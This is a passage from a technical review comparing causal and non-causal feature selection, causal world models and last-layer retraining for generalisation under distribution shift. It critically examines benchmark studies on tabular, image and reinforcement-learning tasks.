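Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

A feature that doesn't improve yes-or-no predictions by itself can improve them in combination with another, because the best guess changes only when the estimated probability crosses 50%. Suppose that a disease affects 20% of people, and that a risk factor and a symptom each raise the probability to 40% on their own. Neither changes the best guess by itself. But if the symptom depends on the risk factor only through the disease, a person with both has a 64% chance of being ill, and the best guess becomes yes.

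### Other ways of choosing features

The hand-sorting could be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to look for the causes. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks and found causes in only one. In four of the others, no subset of features passed its invariance test. The minimax guarantee from the earlier section requires an invariant set, and the training data for these four tasks already gave evidence that no such set exists. But the samples were large (over 120,000 people for income), and a test on samples that large can reject invariance because of differences too small to matter in practice.

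The PC algorithm, a standard method that draws a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence, found causes in four of 14 tasks. In one, it listed the amount a person had recently worked as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly an effect. No set of features chosen by an algorithm did better than the arguably causal set. The causal learning methods, including IRM, also did no better than that set in any of the eight tasks where they could run.

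In another check, the researchers drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. Only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly in an online learning tool, had subsets that beat the full set. All the winning subsets lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Dropping this feature clearly helped, even though the skill is obviously a cause of whether a student gets the answer right. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones.

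Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all features might work because, if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other. This requires people with the same recorded features to have the same chance of a positive outcome in both domains, which is more likely when the records cover more of what matters. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

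### Selecting causes is not the same as having a causal model

The benchmark tests which columns of a table to give an ordinary learner. None of the learners had a causal graph of the whole environment or had to predict the effect of an intervention. They had no labelled examples from the new domain, so the results concern out-of-distribution generalisation, not how fast a learner adapts.

One case that Nastl and Hardt recommend for future work illustrates the difference. In 1997 Gregory Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat those at low risk at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that in such data, patients with asthma died less often than others. Hospitals had a policy of sending them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment protected them. A hospital that relied on a prediction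 of low risk would send these patients home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Keeping only causal features would not solve this problem, because asthma influences the outcome through both the illness and the treatment. The hospital needs to know that the apparent protection comes from intensive care, which a causal model that included treatment would show. The tasks in the benchmark mostly compare groups of people or institutions, so they don't test what happens after somebody acts on a prediction.

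### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues object that many of the features labelled causal lack the stable relation to the target that the theory requires. They re-examined the three tasks in which causal features did worst relative to all features: predicting income, voting, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. They looked at concept shift, a change between domains in how the target depends on the features. Many of the features with the largest concept shifts were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age, poor vision, cognitive difficulty and income in the insurance task. Many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the target in both domains.

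Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded variables influence the outcome. They think the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation fail in these data, not that causal predictors generalise badly when the assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt say nearly the same, since they question how realistic the assumptions are but not the proofs.

Machlanski and colleagues fault Nastl and Hardt's study for not checking that features were stable before including them. But such a check selects features for their stability, whether or not they are causes, and it needs data from more than one domain. Nastl and Hardt chose features by expert knowledge, and someone who does the same with data from only one domain can't run the check.

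The instability Machlanski and colleagues found is evidence against using these features alone, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone mislabelled them. Race, for example, may predict income differently in New England merely because people there differ in education or occupation.

They add that real measurements are noisy, so a poorly measured cause may predict worse than a well-measured effect.

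### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to hidden causes that influence both the features and the target and are more common in some places than others. In the food stamp task, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

An invented example, with new numbers for the clinic, shows how a feature that looks irrelevant can help. Half of the patients in a town live in crowded housing. Of these, 80% drink contaminated water, compared with 20% of the others. The infection rate is 10% among people with neither problem, 30% among those with contaminated water only, 40% among those with crowded housing only, and 60% among those with both. The clinic records whether patients own a car, but not whether their housing is crowded. Owning a car has no effect on infection, but only 10% of people in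 crowded housing own one, compared with 90% of the others.

In a second town only 10% of people live in crowded housing, and everything else works the same way. Among people who drink bad water, 54% are infected in the first town but 39% in the second. The relation between a true cause and its effect has changed, even though all the mechanisms are the same. The table shows how often a doctor is right if she makes the best guesses for the first town and keeps making them after she moves to the second.

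| What the doctor uses | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses "not infected") | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Water | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Water and car ownership | 71.8% | 82.5% |
| Water and housing | 73.0% | 83.4% |

The doctor who uses only the recorded cause does worse in the second town than one who ignores her patients' records. Car ownership makes up most of the difference because it is a good clue to housing, but only as long as people in crowded housing still tend not to own cars.

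Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed the survey year in the income task, the state of residence in the hypertension task, or the hospital in the sepsis task. They suggest that year and state carry information about economic conditions, and that hospitals serve populations with different risks.

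### An information-theoretic account

To make the argument general, Reddy and colleagues break down the mutual information between the target Y and the prediction Ŷ. Let φ be the representation that the learner computes from the features, and let E be the environment. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)].

I(φ; Y | E) is the information the representation contains about the target within an environment. I(φ; Y | Ŷ) is the part of the representation's information about the target that is missing from the final prediction. The terms in brackets measure differences between environments. I(Y; E) measures how much the target's frequency differs between environments, and I(φ; E) does the same for the representation. I(Y; E | φ) is concept shift, the information about the target that a learner who knows φ would still gain from knowing the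 environment. I(φ; E | Y) measures how much the representation varies between environments among cases with the same target.

The formula shows why removing all information about the environment can make predictions worse. Some methods train a representation to make I(φ; E) zero, but this term has a plus sign in the formula. In the clinic, a doctor who discarded every clue to a patient's town would also discard the clues to housing.

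Adding a feature like car ownership increases the information available within each environment. Reddy and colleagues argue that it also reduces concept shift. In the example, the infection rate among people with bad water differs by 15 percentage points between the towns, but the difference is 5 points among those without a car and 8 points among those with one.

They then claim that when a hidden cause of both features and target shifts, the two brackets cancel, so a learner should simply extract as much information as possible within each environment. This step is not sound in general, because their argument gives the two brackets opposite signs, while the rules of mutual information make them equal. The argument can therefore hold only when both are zero. Suppose everyone in one town has crowded housing, bad water and an infection, and nobody in another town of the same size has any of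 them. Water then predicts infection perfectly across the two towns, giving 1 bit of information, but it gives no information about infection within either town.

The case for stand-ins does not depend on that claim, because Reddy and colleagues also support their use with simulated data. In one simulation, a hidden variable influences a feature, the target and several extra covariates. Prediction error in new environments fell as they added more of the covariates. In a related simulation, y rose with x inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of x for each environment, such as its mean, corrected the sign. This method already involves a mild form of adaptation, because a learner in a new environment must first collect a batch of cases there, though it doesn't need to know their outcomes.

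The evidence that hidden causes explain the results on real benchmarks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimate concept shift in eight datasets and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of them. A yes-or-no target contains at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right as stated. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest possible hidden causes in the datasets. The results could also have other explanations. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the target's own mechanism would shift between states even if the records listed every cause.

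*When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides for the 2026 conference version of the paper, states the conclusion more defensibly, saying that non-causal covariates help a learner approximate invariance. On this account, the success of models that use all features is consistent with the theory of causal prediction, because the extra features partly make up for unrecorded direct causes.

### Are the shifts strong enough?

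In the regression from the earlier section, using every feature was better until the spurious relation lost half its strength. A benchmark with milder shifts will therefore favour using all features, whatever the merits of causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues think this explains the benchmark results, since the relation between the non-causal features and the target hardly changed in these datasets. They cite a 2024 workshop paper by Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, for a condition called spurious correlation reversal. The idea is that a small shift may not cancel the advantage a predictor gets from using spurious features.

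Nastl and Hardt simulated data from a known graph with causal, anti-causal and spurious features and hidden common causes, then shifted one kind of variable at a time by increasing amounts. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in the new domain, except when only the anti-causal features shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, using only the causal features was more accurate.

However, if benchmark designers accepted only datasets in which spurious relations reverse, causal features would win almost by construction. Nastl and Hardt anticipate such concerns and place the burden of proof on those who favour causal methods, who should produce real datasets where the methods succeed. That is a fair demand of anyone who recommends causal selection for everyday predictions about a new region or group of people, where the 16 tasks are direct evidence against it. The demand has less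 force for the rare and severe changes that the minimax result is about, because a collection of ordinary datasets would contain few of them.

Nastl and Hardt mention one candidate from hospital records. Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care data from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital's record-keeping system changed, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, remained accurate. It is not clear that this result favors causal features, since the grouping is a state abstraction that ignores how the staff entered each measurement. But the more selective representation was more robust to a real change.

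### Image benchmarks

Nobody can sort pixels into causes and effects by hand, so tests on images compare training methods instead of sets of features. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with common rules for training and selecting models. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary, no method for generalising to new domains, IRM included, systematically beat ordinary training (ERM). Gardner and colleagues later found much the same on tabular data. Nastl and Hardt also cite more promising results from 2024 by Salaudeen and Koyejo on recognising wild animals and distinguishing urban from non-urban scenes.

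A paper from October 2026 reports better results on three of the DomainBed datasets. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that earlier methods failed because each assumed one causal structure and imposed the matching invariance, which discards useful information if the structure is wrong. They consider three possibilities:

- The target causes the features. The representation should then have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same target.
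- The features cause the target, and a hidden variable influences the features. The target should then depend on the representation in the same way everywhere, which is the condition that IRM tries to enforce.
- A hidden variable influences the target and, by another route, some of the features. The overall distribution of the representation should then be the same everywhere.

During training, the method measures how badly the current representation violates each invariance condition. It adds a penalty based mainly on the smallest violation, so the network moves towards whichever condition it can satisfy without losing accuracy. On simulated data with 5,000 cases, the method identified the right structure at least 95% of the time. On data generated from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

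In the image tests, the network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out. With the PACS dataset, for instance, it might learn to recognise dogs and guitars in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise them in sketches. The table gives average accuracy in the domain left out.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Behnam and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
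| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The gains over the best competing method (2.1, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points) are large for these benchmarks, but there are reasons for caution. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty's strength by accuracy in the test domain, which nobody could do with a truly new domain, and ERM has no such penalty to adjust. The structure they inferred for PACS also depended on which domain they left out. A statistical test rejected all three invariances in every case, so the method had found only the closest of three wrong descriptions of the causal structure.

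On the coloured digits from the earlier section, the paper's method reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. This is a clear improvement, but random guessing would score 50%, so the network was still relying on colour.

Behnam and Wang also kept the network's early layers fixed for their main image results. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, their method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. The network was pretrained on similar photographs, which left little room for improvement. The main results showed larger gains on paintings, cartoons and sketches, so those images would be a better test of whether inferring the causal structure still helps when the whole network is trained.

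## Reinforcement-learning experiments with changed scenes, goals and dynamics

A reinforcement-learning agent can face changes that the prediction benchmarks leave out, such as a new goal or a change in how the world responds to its actions. Existing experiments tend to favour the approach they test. Researchers have tested narrow representations mainly on changed scenes, where ignoring irrelevant details helps, and causal models mainly on changed dynamics, where knowing the mechanisms helps.

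### Changed scenes

Many world models learn by reconstruction. They compress each camera image, predict the next one, and improve by reducing the error in every pixel. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, works this way and is a common baseline. A weakness of reconstruction is that larger objects account for more of the error, regardless of their importance.

Suppose a 64-by-64 image shows a ball of 4 pixels in front of a moving video. If a model's reconstruction omits the ball and each of those pixels is off by 1, the squared error is 4. If the other 4,092 pixels are each off by 0.05, they add 10.2, and halving each pixel's error to 0.025 reduces the total by 7.7. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by reproducing the video more accurately than by keeping the ball, even if the task is to catch the ball.

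In 2021 Amy Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training an encoder on a bisimulation distance, without reconstruction. They replaced the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with natural videos, and the agent learned to ignore them. Another method from that year, Task Informed Abstractions, keeps reconstruction but splits it between a task model and a distractor model. Each model reconstructs part of the image, and a learned mask combines the parts.

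Denoised MDPs, described earlier, also separate what the agent can control from what it can't. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that this method successfully distinguishes relevant from irrelevant information, but performs only moderately and less consistently with distractions. That paper proposes a competing method, so its assessment is not neutral.

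*Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) deals with distractors that a world model can learn to predict but that are useless for choosing actions. It builds on the third version of Dreamer and calculates how sensitive the agent's policy is to each pixel. A segmentation network groups the pixels into objects, and the method then gives more weight to prediction errors on the objects that affect the policy. If the ball's pixels counted a thousand times as much as the others, leaving out the ball would add 4,000 to the prediction error instead of 4.

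The method also trains a small network to recover the agent's last action from the encoded image, and trains the encoder to prevent this. An inverse model instead keeps whatever reveals the action. Dreamer's world model receives the action separately, so the encoded image does not need to reveal it.

These weights depend on the policy for the current goal, so training does little to make the world model represent something like the lamp in the rat's box. A method that protects against changed scenes can therefore make an agent slower to adapt to changed goals.

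### Robot policies trained on whole images

Reconstruction sometimes works even when the scene changes. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, to reduce each picture of a robot finger and a cube in a bowl to ten numbers. They then froze the networks and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, some to reach the cube and others to push it to a target.

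The autoencoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of them. The policies were then tested on the other four colours, on colours that were new to both the policies and the autoencoders, on a sphere instead of a cube, and finally on a real robot. They were not trained in any of these new conditions, so the tests measure out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

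With a sphere in familiar colours, all of the reaching policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. When the sphere's colour was also new to the autoencoder, almost 70% still did. On the real robot, the researchers used a green and a blue cube to test 50 policies that they expected to transfer well. About 80% of these policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube.

A high score in training predicted a high score with the four held-out colours, but not with colours that the autoencoder had never seen. A simple test of the representation was a much better predictor. The researchers trained a small network to extract the cube's position and other facts from the ten numbers, then checked whether it still worked on pictures from outside the training distribution. Most of the test's predictive value came from the cube's position and rotation. After the change, these policies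 mainly needed to still be able to extract the task-relevant variables.

Träuble and colleagues also tested whether it helps to store each fact about the scene in its own number, a property called disentanglement. Disentangled representations had a weak advantage with the held-out colours. They also tended to contain more readable information, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Encouraging the policies to rely on fewer inputs improved generalisation overall but did not make disentanglement useful.

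This is a warning for causal representation learning, which usually tries to recover separate variables first. But separate variables alone don't make a causal model. The experiment also used only representations from autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a bisimulation method would have done better.

### An agent that receives the right inputs

In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with new experiments, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a striking advantage for what they call causal features. Their main test uses CartPole, a simulation where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Four numbers describe the physical state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed.

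The researchers added eight inputs that signalled the best action during training and became pure noise in the test. A standard agent received all twelve inputs, while the "causal" agent received only the original four. Both used the PPO algorithm. The researchers used three versions of the pole and ran each experiment three to five times.

| Pole | Four correct inputs: training → test | All twelve inputs: training → test |
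|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 → 500 | 416 → 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 → 487 | 460 → 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 346 → 347 | 490 → 14 |

The standard agent lost over 95% of its score in every version, while the other agent lost almost nothing. With the heavy pole, however, the standard agent scored far higher in training, where the shortcut still worked and made the task easier. The four correct inputs are enough to balance the pole, so the other agent's lower score of 346 must come from what it had learned, not from missing information.

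This experiment shows how much it helps an agent to know the right features. It doesn't show that an agent can find them, because the researchers removed the misleading inputs by hand. To test that, they would need to give the causal agent all twelve inputs and let it learn which to ignore. The training data came from four domains with different versions of the signal, so a method that searches for stable relations could have compared them across domains.

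The experiment also doesn't test a causal model, because the successful agent has no causal graph and never predicts the effect of an intervention. It has the task-relevant variables, so its success supports narrow representations as much as causal ones. A learner that kept everything it could control might even have kept the shortcut signal, which depended on the cart and the pole that the agent moves.

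Other experiments in the survey have a similar problem. In one, a hidden variable determines at the start of each episode which action is best. Across four small games, a standard agent succeeded in 74.7% of episodes on average, while an agent that inferred the hidden variable from the episode so far succeeded in 98.7%, matching an agent that was told the answer. But the standard agent had no memory, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of causal reasoning from that of memory.

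In the simplest of the four games, each step gives a hint that is right 65% of the time. A majority vote over twelve such hints would be right about 85% of the time, but the agent's classifier was always right. It also received the rewards, which were probably more informative than the hints. An ordinary agent with memory could have used the same information.

The survey also tests visual transfer, using a method meant to keep causal content and relearn only the visual style. After training on a clean racing game, the agent scored −43.0 with heavy visual distractions, and −13.1 after 10,000 steps of practice with them. The survey calls this a 69% gain. But the game subtracts 0.1 points per frame and awards 1,000 points for covering the whole track. If each attempt lasted the full 1,000 frames, the car went from covering about 6% of the track to about 9%. The survey also omits the scores for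 retraining the whole network and for retraining the encoder without causal structure, two comparisons that could show whether that structure helped.

Some methods do learn the relevant variables from images. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested theirs on three small grid-based games, one with a taxi, one with four connected rooms, and one with a key and a door. In five runs of each, it recovered the controllable variables more cleanly than three competing methods, as measured by how well each learned number predicted one true variable and no others. Given the robot-finger results, it is unclear whether such clean variables would help an agent after a change.

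### Changed goals

When only the goal changes, the best representation depends on which distinctions the new goal requires. In an invented example, a rat starts each trial on a random square of a three-by-three grid. It may stay or move one square left, right, up or down, and walls block moves off the grid. It earns a point if it ends the trial in the right-hand column.

"Move right" is a best action on every square, so a representation that merges all squares with the same best action has a single state. A reward-predictive representation merges squares only if every sequence of actions leads to the same rewards from each. Here it has three states, one for each column. The table shows the average score after the rat has relearned its actions but kept its old representation.

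| Representation | Right column pays (old goal) | Middle column pays | Middle row pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action (1 state) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward-predictive (3 states) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every square (9 states) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

All three representations are equally good for the old goal. The reward-predictive one also works for any new goal that concerns columns, but not for goals that concern rows.

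In 2020 Lucas Lehnert, Michael Littman and Michael Frank compared the two kinds of compressed representation in simulations. They found that reward-predictive abstractions can be reused in tasks with different rewards and different transitions, while abstractions that only maximise reward in the old task did not transfer in this way. A reward-predictive abstraction can be reused because it records only which states are equivalent. The agent still has to learn the new rewards and transitions, but for far fewer states. This works only if the equivalent states remain equivalent. In the grid, squares in the same column stop being equivalent when a row starts to give reward.

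This makes the contrast between narrow and wide representations less sharp. Bisimulation leaves out the lamp in the rat's box and fails when the lamp becomes valuable, but a similar criterion still works after a change of column. In both cases, the representation transfers if the old goal happened to require the same distinctions as the new one.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari video games, uses a model that predicts rewards, values and the program's own choice of actions, but doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that such models were poor at evaluating policies unlike those that produced the training data, which limited how much planning could further improve the agent's behaviour.

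MuZero succeeds anyway partly because its search favours actions to which its learned policy assigns high probability. This keeps the search where the model is more accurate. Value equivalence, covered earlier, guarantees good planning if a model gives the right values for all the relevant policies, but the experiments indicate that a trained model may be accurate only for policies like those that generated its training data.

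He et al. changed the policy but not the goal. A new goal would be harder for MuZero because its model predicts rewards and values for the old one. The agent could learn new predictions from the old internal state, but the original training did not require that state to contain the information the new goal depends on.

World models that learn without a goal have done better at this. In 2020 Ramanan Sekar and colleagues let an agent explore simulated robot bodies with no reward, seeking situations where its ensemble of predictions disagreed. They then gave it tasks and let it train inside its own world model, without further experience of the simulation. It almost matched an agent that had been given the rewards from the start.

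V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta released in 2025, extends this approach to real robots. It learned from a large collection of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video, none of it labelled with rewards. Researchers then used it to make robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects, giving it a picture of the desired result as the goal. They collected no training data from those two robots.

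These results favour broad models when goals change, but not necessarily causal ones. Both systems learn what their actions lead to without a graph of which variables cause which. The results agree with the theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues that an agent needs a model of transitions to achieve many goals in a fixed environment.

### Relearning only what changed

When the dynamics change, a model with separate mechanisms should have to relearn only those that changed. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) tested this on a simulation of four particles that attract or repel one another. The agent's action pushes one particle. The changes included removing a spring, making a particle heavier, and preventing a particle from moving along one axis.

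The method compresses each observation into a set of variables and learns a separate mechanism for each. Every mechanism receives only the variables that a learned graph lists as its causes. In each environment, a switch for every variable selects either the shared mechanism or a replacement for that environment. Training maximises

(fit to the data) − λ₁ × (number of arrows) − λ₂ × (number of replaced mechanisms).

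The last term encodes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The model replaces a mechanism only if doing so improves the fit by more than the penalty λ₂.

Lei and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the world model used in early Dreamer agents. One version learned a single set of dynamics for all environments, and the other learned a separate set for each. All three models trained on 2,000 trajectories from an undisturbed environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones, then received a small amount of data from a new environment in which one particle could no longer move freely.

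With little data, both baselines overfitted, while the causal method predicted much more accurately. All the models improved with more data. When the observations were mixtures of the particles' coordinates, the causal method needed only a single trajectory to identify the one variable whose mechanism had changed.

This is direct evidence for fast adaptation after a mechanism shift. Every model had the same data, so extra data can't explain the result. But the method also restricts each mechanism to a few causes and changes only a few mechanisms at a time, and these two features could explain it. A model with separately replaceable mechanisms but no causal graph might have adapted just as quickly, and the experiment didn't test one.

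The test also suits the method unusually well, because each new environment differs in only a few mechanisms and the causal graph is supposed to stay the same. The model needed 12,000 trajectories, 10,000 of them from deliberately altered environments, before it could adapt from a single trajectory. The environments had no rewards, so the test measured prediction error. Better predictions may help an agent choose actions, but a model can also accurately predict things that the agent's task doesn't require.

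### Causal relations that depend on the situation

A single causal graph can be too rigid. Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, and in the rat's box, pressing the lever affects the feeder only while the tone sounds. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a model that learns several graphs and a rule for choosing between them, together called a meta-causal graph.

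Their agent also runs its own experiments. It estimates the probability that each possible arrow exists and seeks situations in which it is most uncertain which arrows exist. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 bit of uncertainty, compared with only 0.08 bits for an arrow with a probability of 0.99. The agent then sets a variable to a new value and checks which other variables change.

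The main tests use a simulated chemistry set in which the state of the objects determines the causal graph. After training, Zhao and colleagues used noise to corrupt the values of two, four or six objects. The table averages their results over two versions of the environment and the three noise levels, with eight runs of each experiment. The last column comes from a separate robot-arm task in which they corrupted positions and colours.

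| Model | How it represents dynamics | Prediction accuracy | Reward, chemistry | Reward, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Every variable may affect every other | 28.9% | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Neural Production Systems | Sparse, modular rules | 30.2% | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Causal Dynamics Learning | One causal graph | 37.9% | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Fine-grained Causal Dynamics Learning | Graph depends on the state | 50.4% | 12.1 | 2.8 |
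| Meta-causal graph | Graph depends on the state, agent intervenes | 52.5% | 13.5 | 3.2 |

In the chemistry set, the sparse, modular model earned no more reward than the multilayer perceptron, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gains. A single causal graph helped, and letting the graph depend on the state helped more. The agent's interventions added only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

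In the robot-arm task, by contrast, the model with a single causal graph earned about half as much reward as the multilayer perceptron, which has no graph. A causal model that uses one graph for a changing situation can therefore do worse than a model with no causal structure.

These experiments don't clearly show how much the interventions contribute. Removing one of the two components that use them lowered average accuracy to 49.6%, and removing the other lowered it to 48.0%, both slightly below the best competitor. But in two of the six chemistry settings, one of these reduced versions did better than the complete one. The results also varied considerably between runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that interventions require resources and that an agent can't reach every state it would need to test.

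These tests don't change the underlying mechanisms. The same complete set of rules covers locked and unlocked doors, and the noise changes the values of variables but not how other variables respond to them. A graph may help because it limits which variables each prediction uses. A multilayer perceptron uses every variable in each prediction, so noise in one object can disturb its predictions for all of them. The full causal model consists of many narrow predictors, each of which uses only one object's listed causes and is unaffected by noise elsewhere.

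### A causal module added to existing models

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal module to eight existing world models and compare each one with and without it. The module turns the model's internal state into variables connected by a learned matrix A, whose entries give the strength of each arrow. A penalty discourages loops:

tr(exp(A∘A)) − d,

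where A∘A squares each entry, d is the number of variables and tr adds up the diagonal. Each power of the matrix adds a positive amount to the diagonal if there is a loop of that length, so the penalty is zero only if there are no loops. Two variables with one arrow of strength 1 between them have a penalty of 0, but an arrow in each direction raises it to about 1.09.

To test the models, the researchers altered a variable in a simulation, for instance by moving one of three orbiting bodies, and simulated what would happen next. Each model then had to pick the correct next observation from a list that included wrong ones. The table shows the success rate averaged over the eight models.

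| Simulation | Without the module | With the module | Models that improved / got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-body physics | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 / 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 / 3 |
| Two-dimensional shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 / 4 |
| Three-dimensional cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 / 3 |

The largest gain was in physics, where two models improved from about 11% to 41%. Elsewhere the average gains were small, and almost as many models got worse as improved. The module also made some predictions without interventions worse. In the chemistry simulation, one model's success rate at predicting ten steps ahead without an intervention fell from 78% to 25%.

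A further test on one of the physics models gives reason to doubt that the causal module caused most of the gain. The models with the module were trained in three stages, but the plain models were not. The plain model had a success rate of 11.5%. Staged training alone raised it to 27.7%, and adding the module raised it to 31.0%, so about five-sixths of the improvement came without the module.

The remaining 3.3 points could easily be chance, since the experiments used a single random seed. In the main comparison, the same model with the module reached only 15.0%. During training, the module could also learn from the simulation's true state, such as positions and velocities, which the plain models did not use. When Ding and colleagues removed this information, success at ordinary one-step prediction fell from 91% to 9%. As in the CartPole study, part of the causal method's success depends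 on researchers specifying the relevant variables.

The experiment measures whether a model can recognise the result of an intervention, an ability a planner would need. None of these models chose actions, so the experiment does not measure whether an agent using one would earn more reward after a change.

### What an equal comparison would require

None of these experiments trains a narrow learner and a full-model learner on the same data and then tests both on a changed scene, a changed goal and changed dynamics. Ignoring what the task doesn't require helps an agent when backgrounds are distracting, but hurts it when a new goal depends on what it ignored. An agent could therefore do best in one kind of test and worst in another. Combining scores from separate studies can't show this, because the studies use different environments, baselines and amounts of training.

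A fair test could use a larger version of the rat's box, with many lamps and chains and several uncontrollable signals, some of them useful. Every learner would see the same camera images, take the same number of actions, and receive no list of variables. Any actions the causal learner used for experiments would count towards its total. The test would need to compare the causal learner with a sparse model without causal arrows, an ordinary agent with memory, and a narrow learner whose representation could grow after the change.

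Each change would also need a mild and a severe version. A test in which one mechanism changes favours a model built on the assumption that few mechanisms change at once, so another test should alter many together. Researchers would have to report the score immediately after the change, the number of actions needed to recover, and the amount of original training. If a full model saves a hundred actions after each change but needs 10,000 more beforehand, it takes a hundred changes to make up the difference.

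## What large trained networks have learned and can reuse

A third option, besides learning a few task-relevant features or a full causal model, is to learn many features without working out how they cause one another, then decide which to use once conditions have changed. This only works if the learner has already learned the features that the new conditions require, in a form it can reuse.

This approach suits neural network classifiers. Their earlier layers turn an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to choose an answer. A network can therefore fail after its environment changes either because it lacks the right feature or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

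### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that when a network relies on spurious features, the problem is often the weights in its last layer. They used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. In training, about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst.

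With ordinary training (ERM), worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. A network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background scored 38.4% with the backgrounds and 94% without them. Both networks could recognise the birds, though some of this ability may have come from earlier training on a large collection of photographs.

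The remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. To see why this helps, suppose one feature identifies the bird correctly in 90% of images, another identifies the background perfectly, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The last layer is then most accurate overall if it uses the background whenever the two features disagree, which makes it right for 95% of images but none of the mismatched ones. In balanced data, the background carries no information about the bird, so a refitted layer gives it no weight and is right for 90% of images in every group.

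The results on four standard datasets follow this pattern. The averages weight each group by how common it was in training.

| Task (spurious feature) | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA: is the hair blond? (gender) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another? (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
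| CivilComments: is a comment toxic? (mention of a demographic group) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The method roughly matched Group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example. But refitting only the last layer can achieve less than training the whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on images with the texture removed, the share of decisions that followed an object's shape instead of its texture rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

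### What later work found

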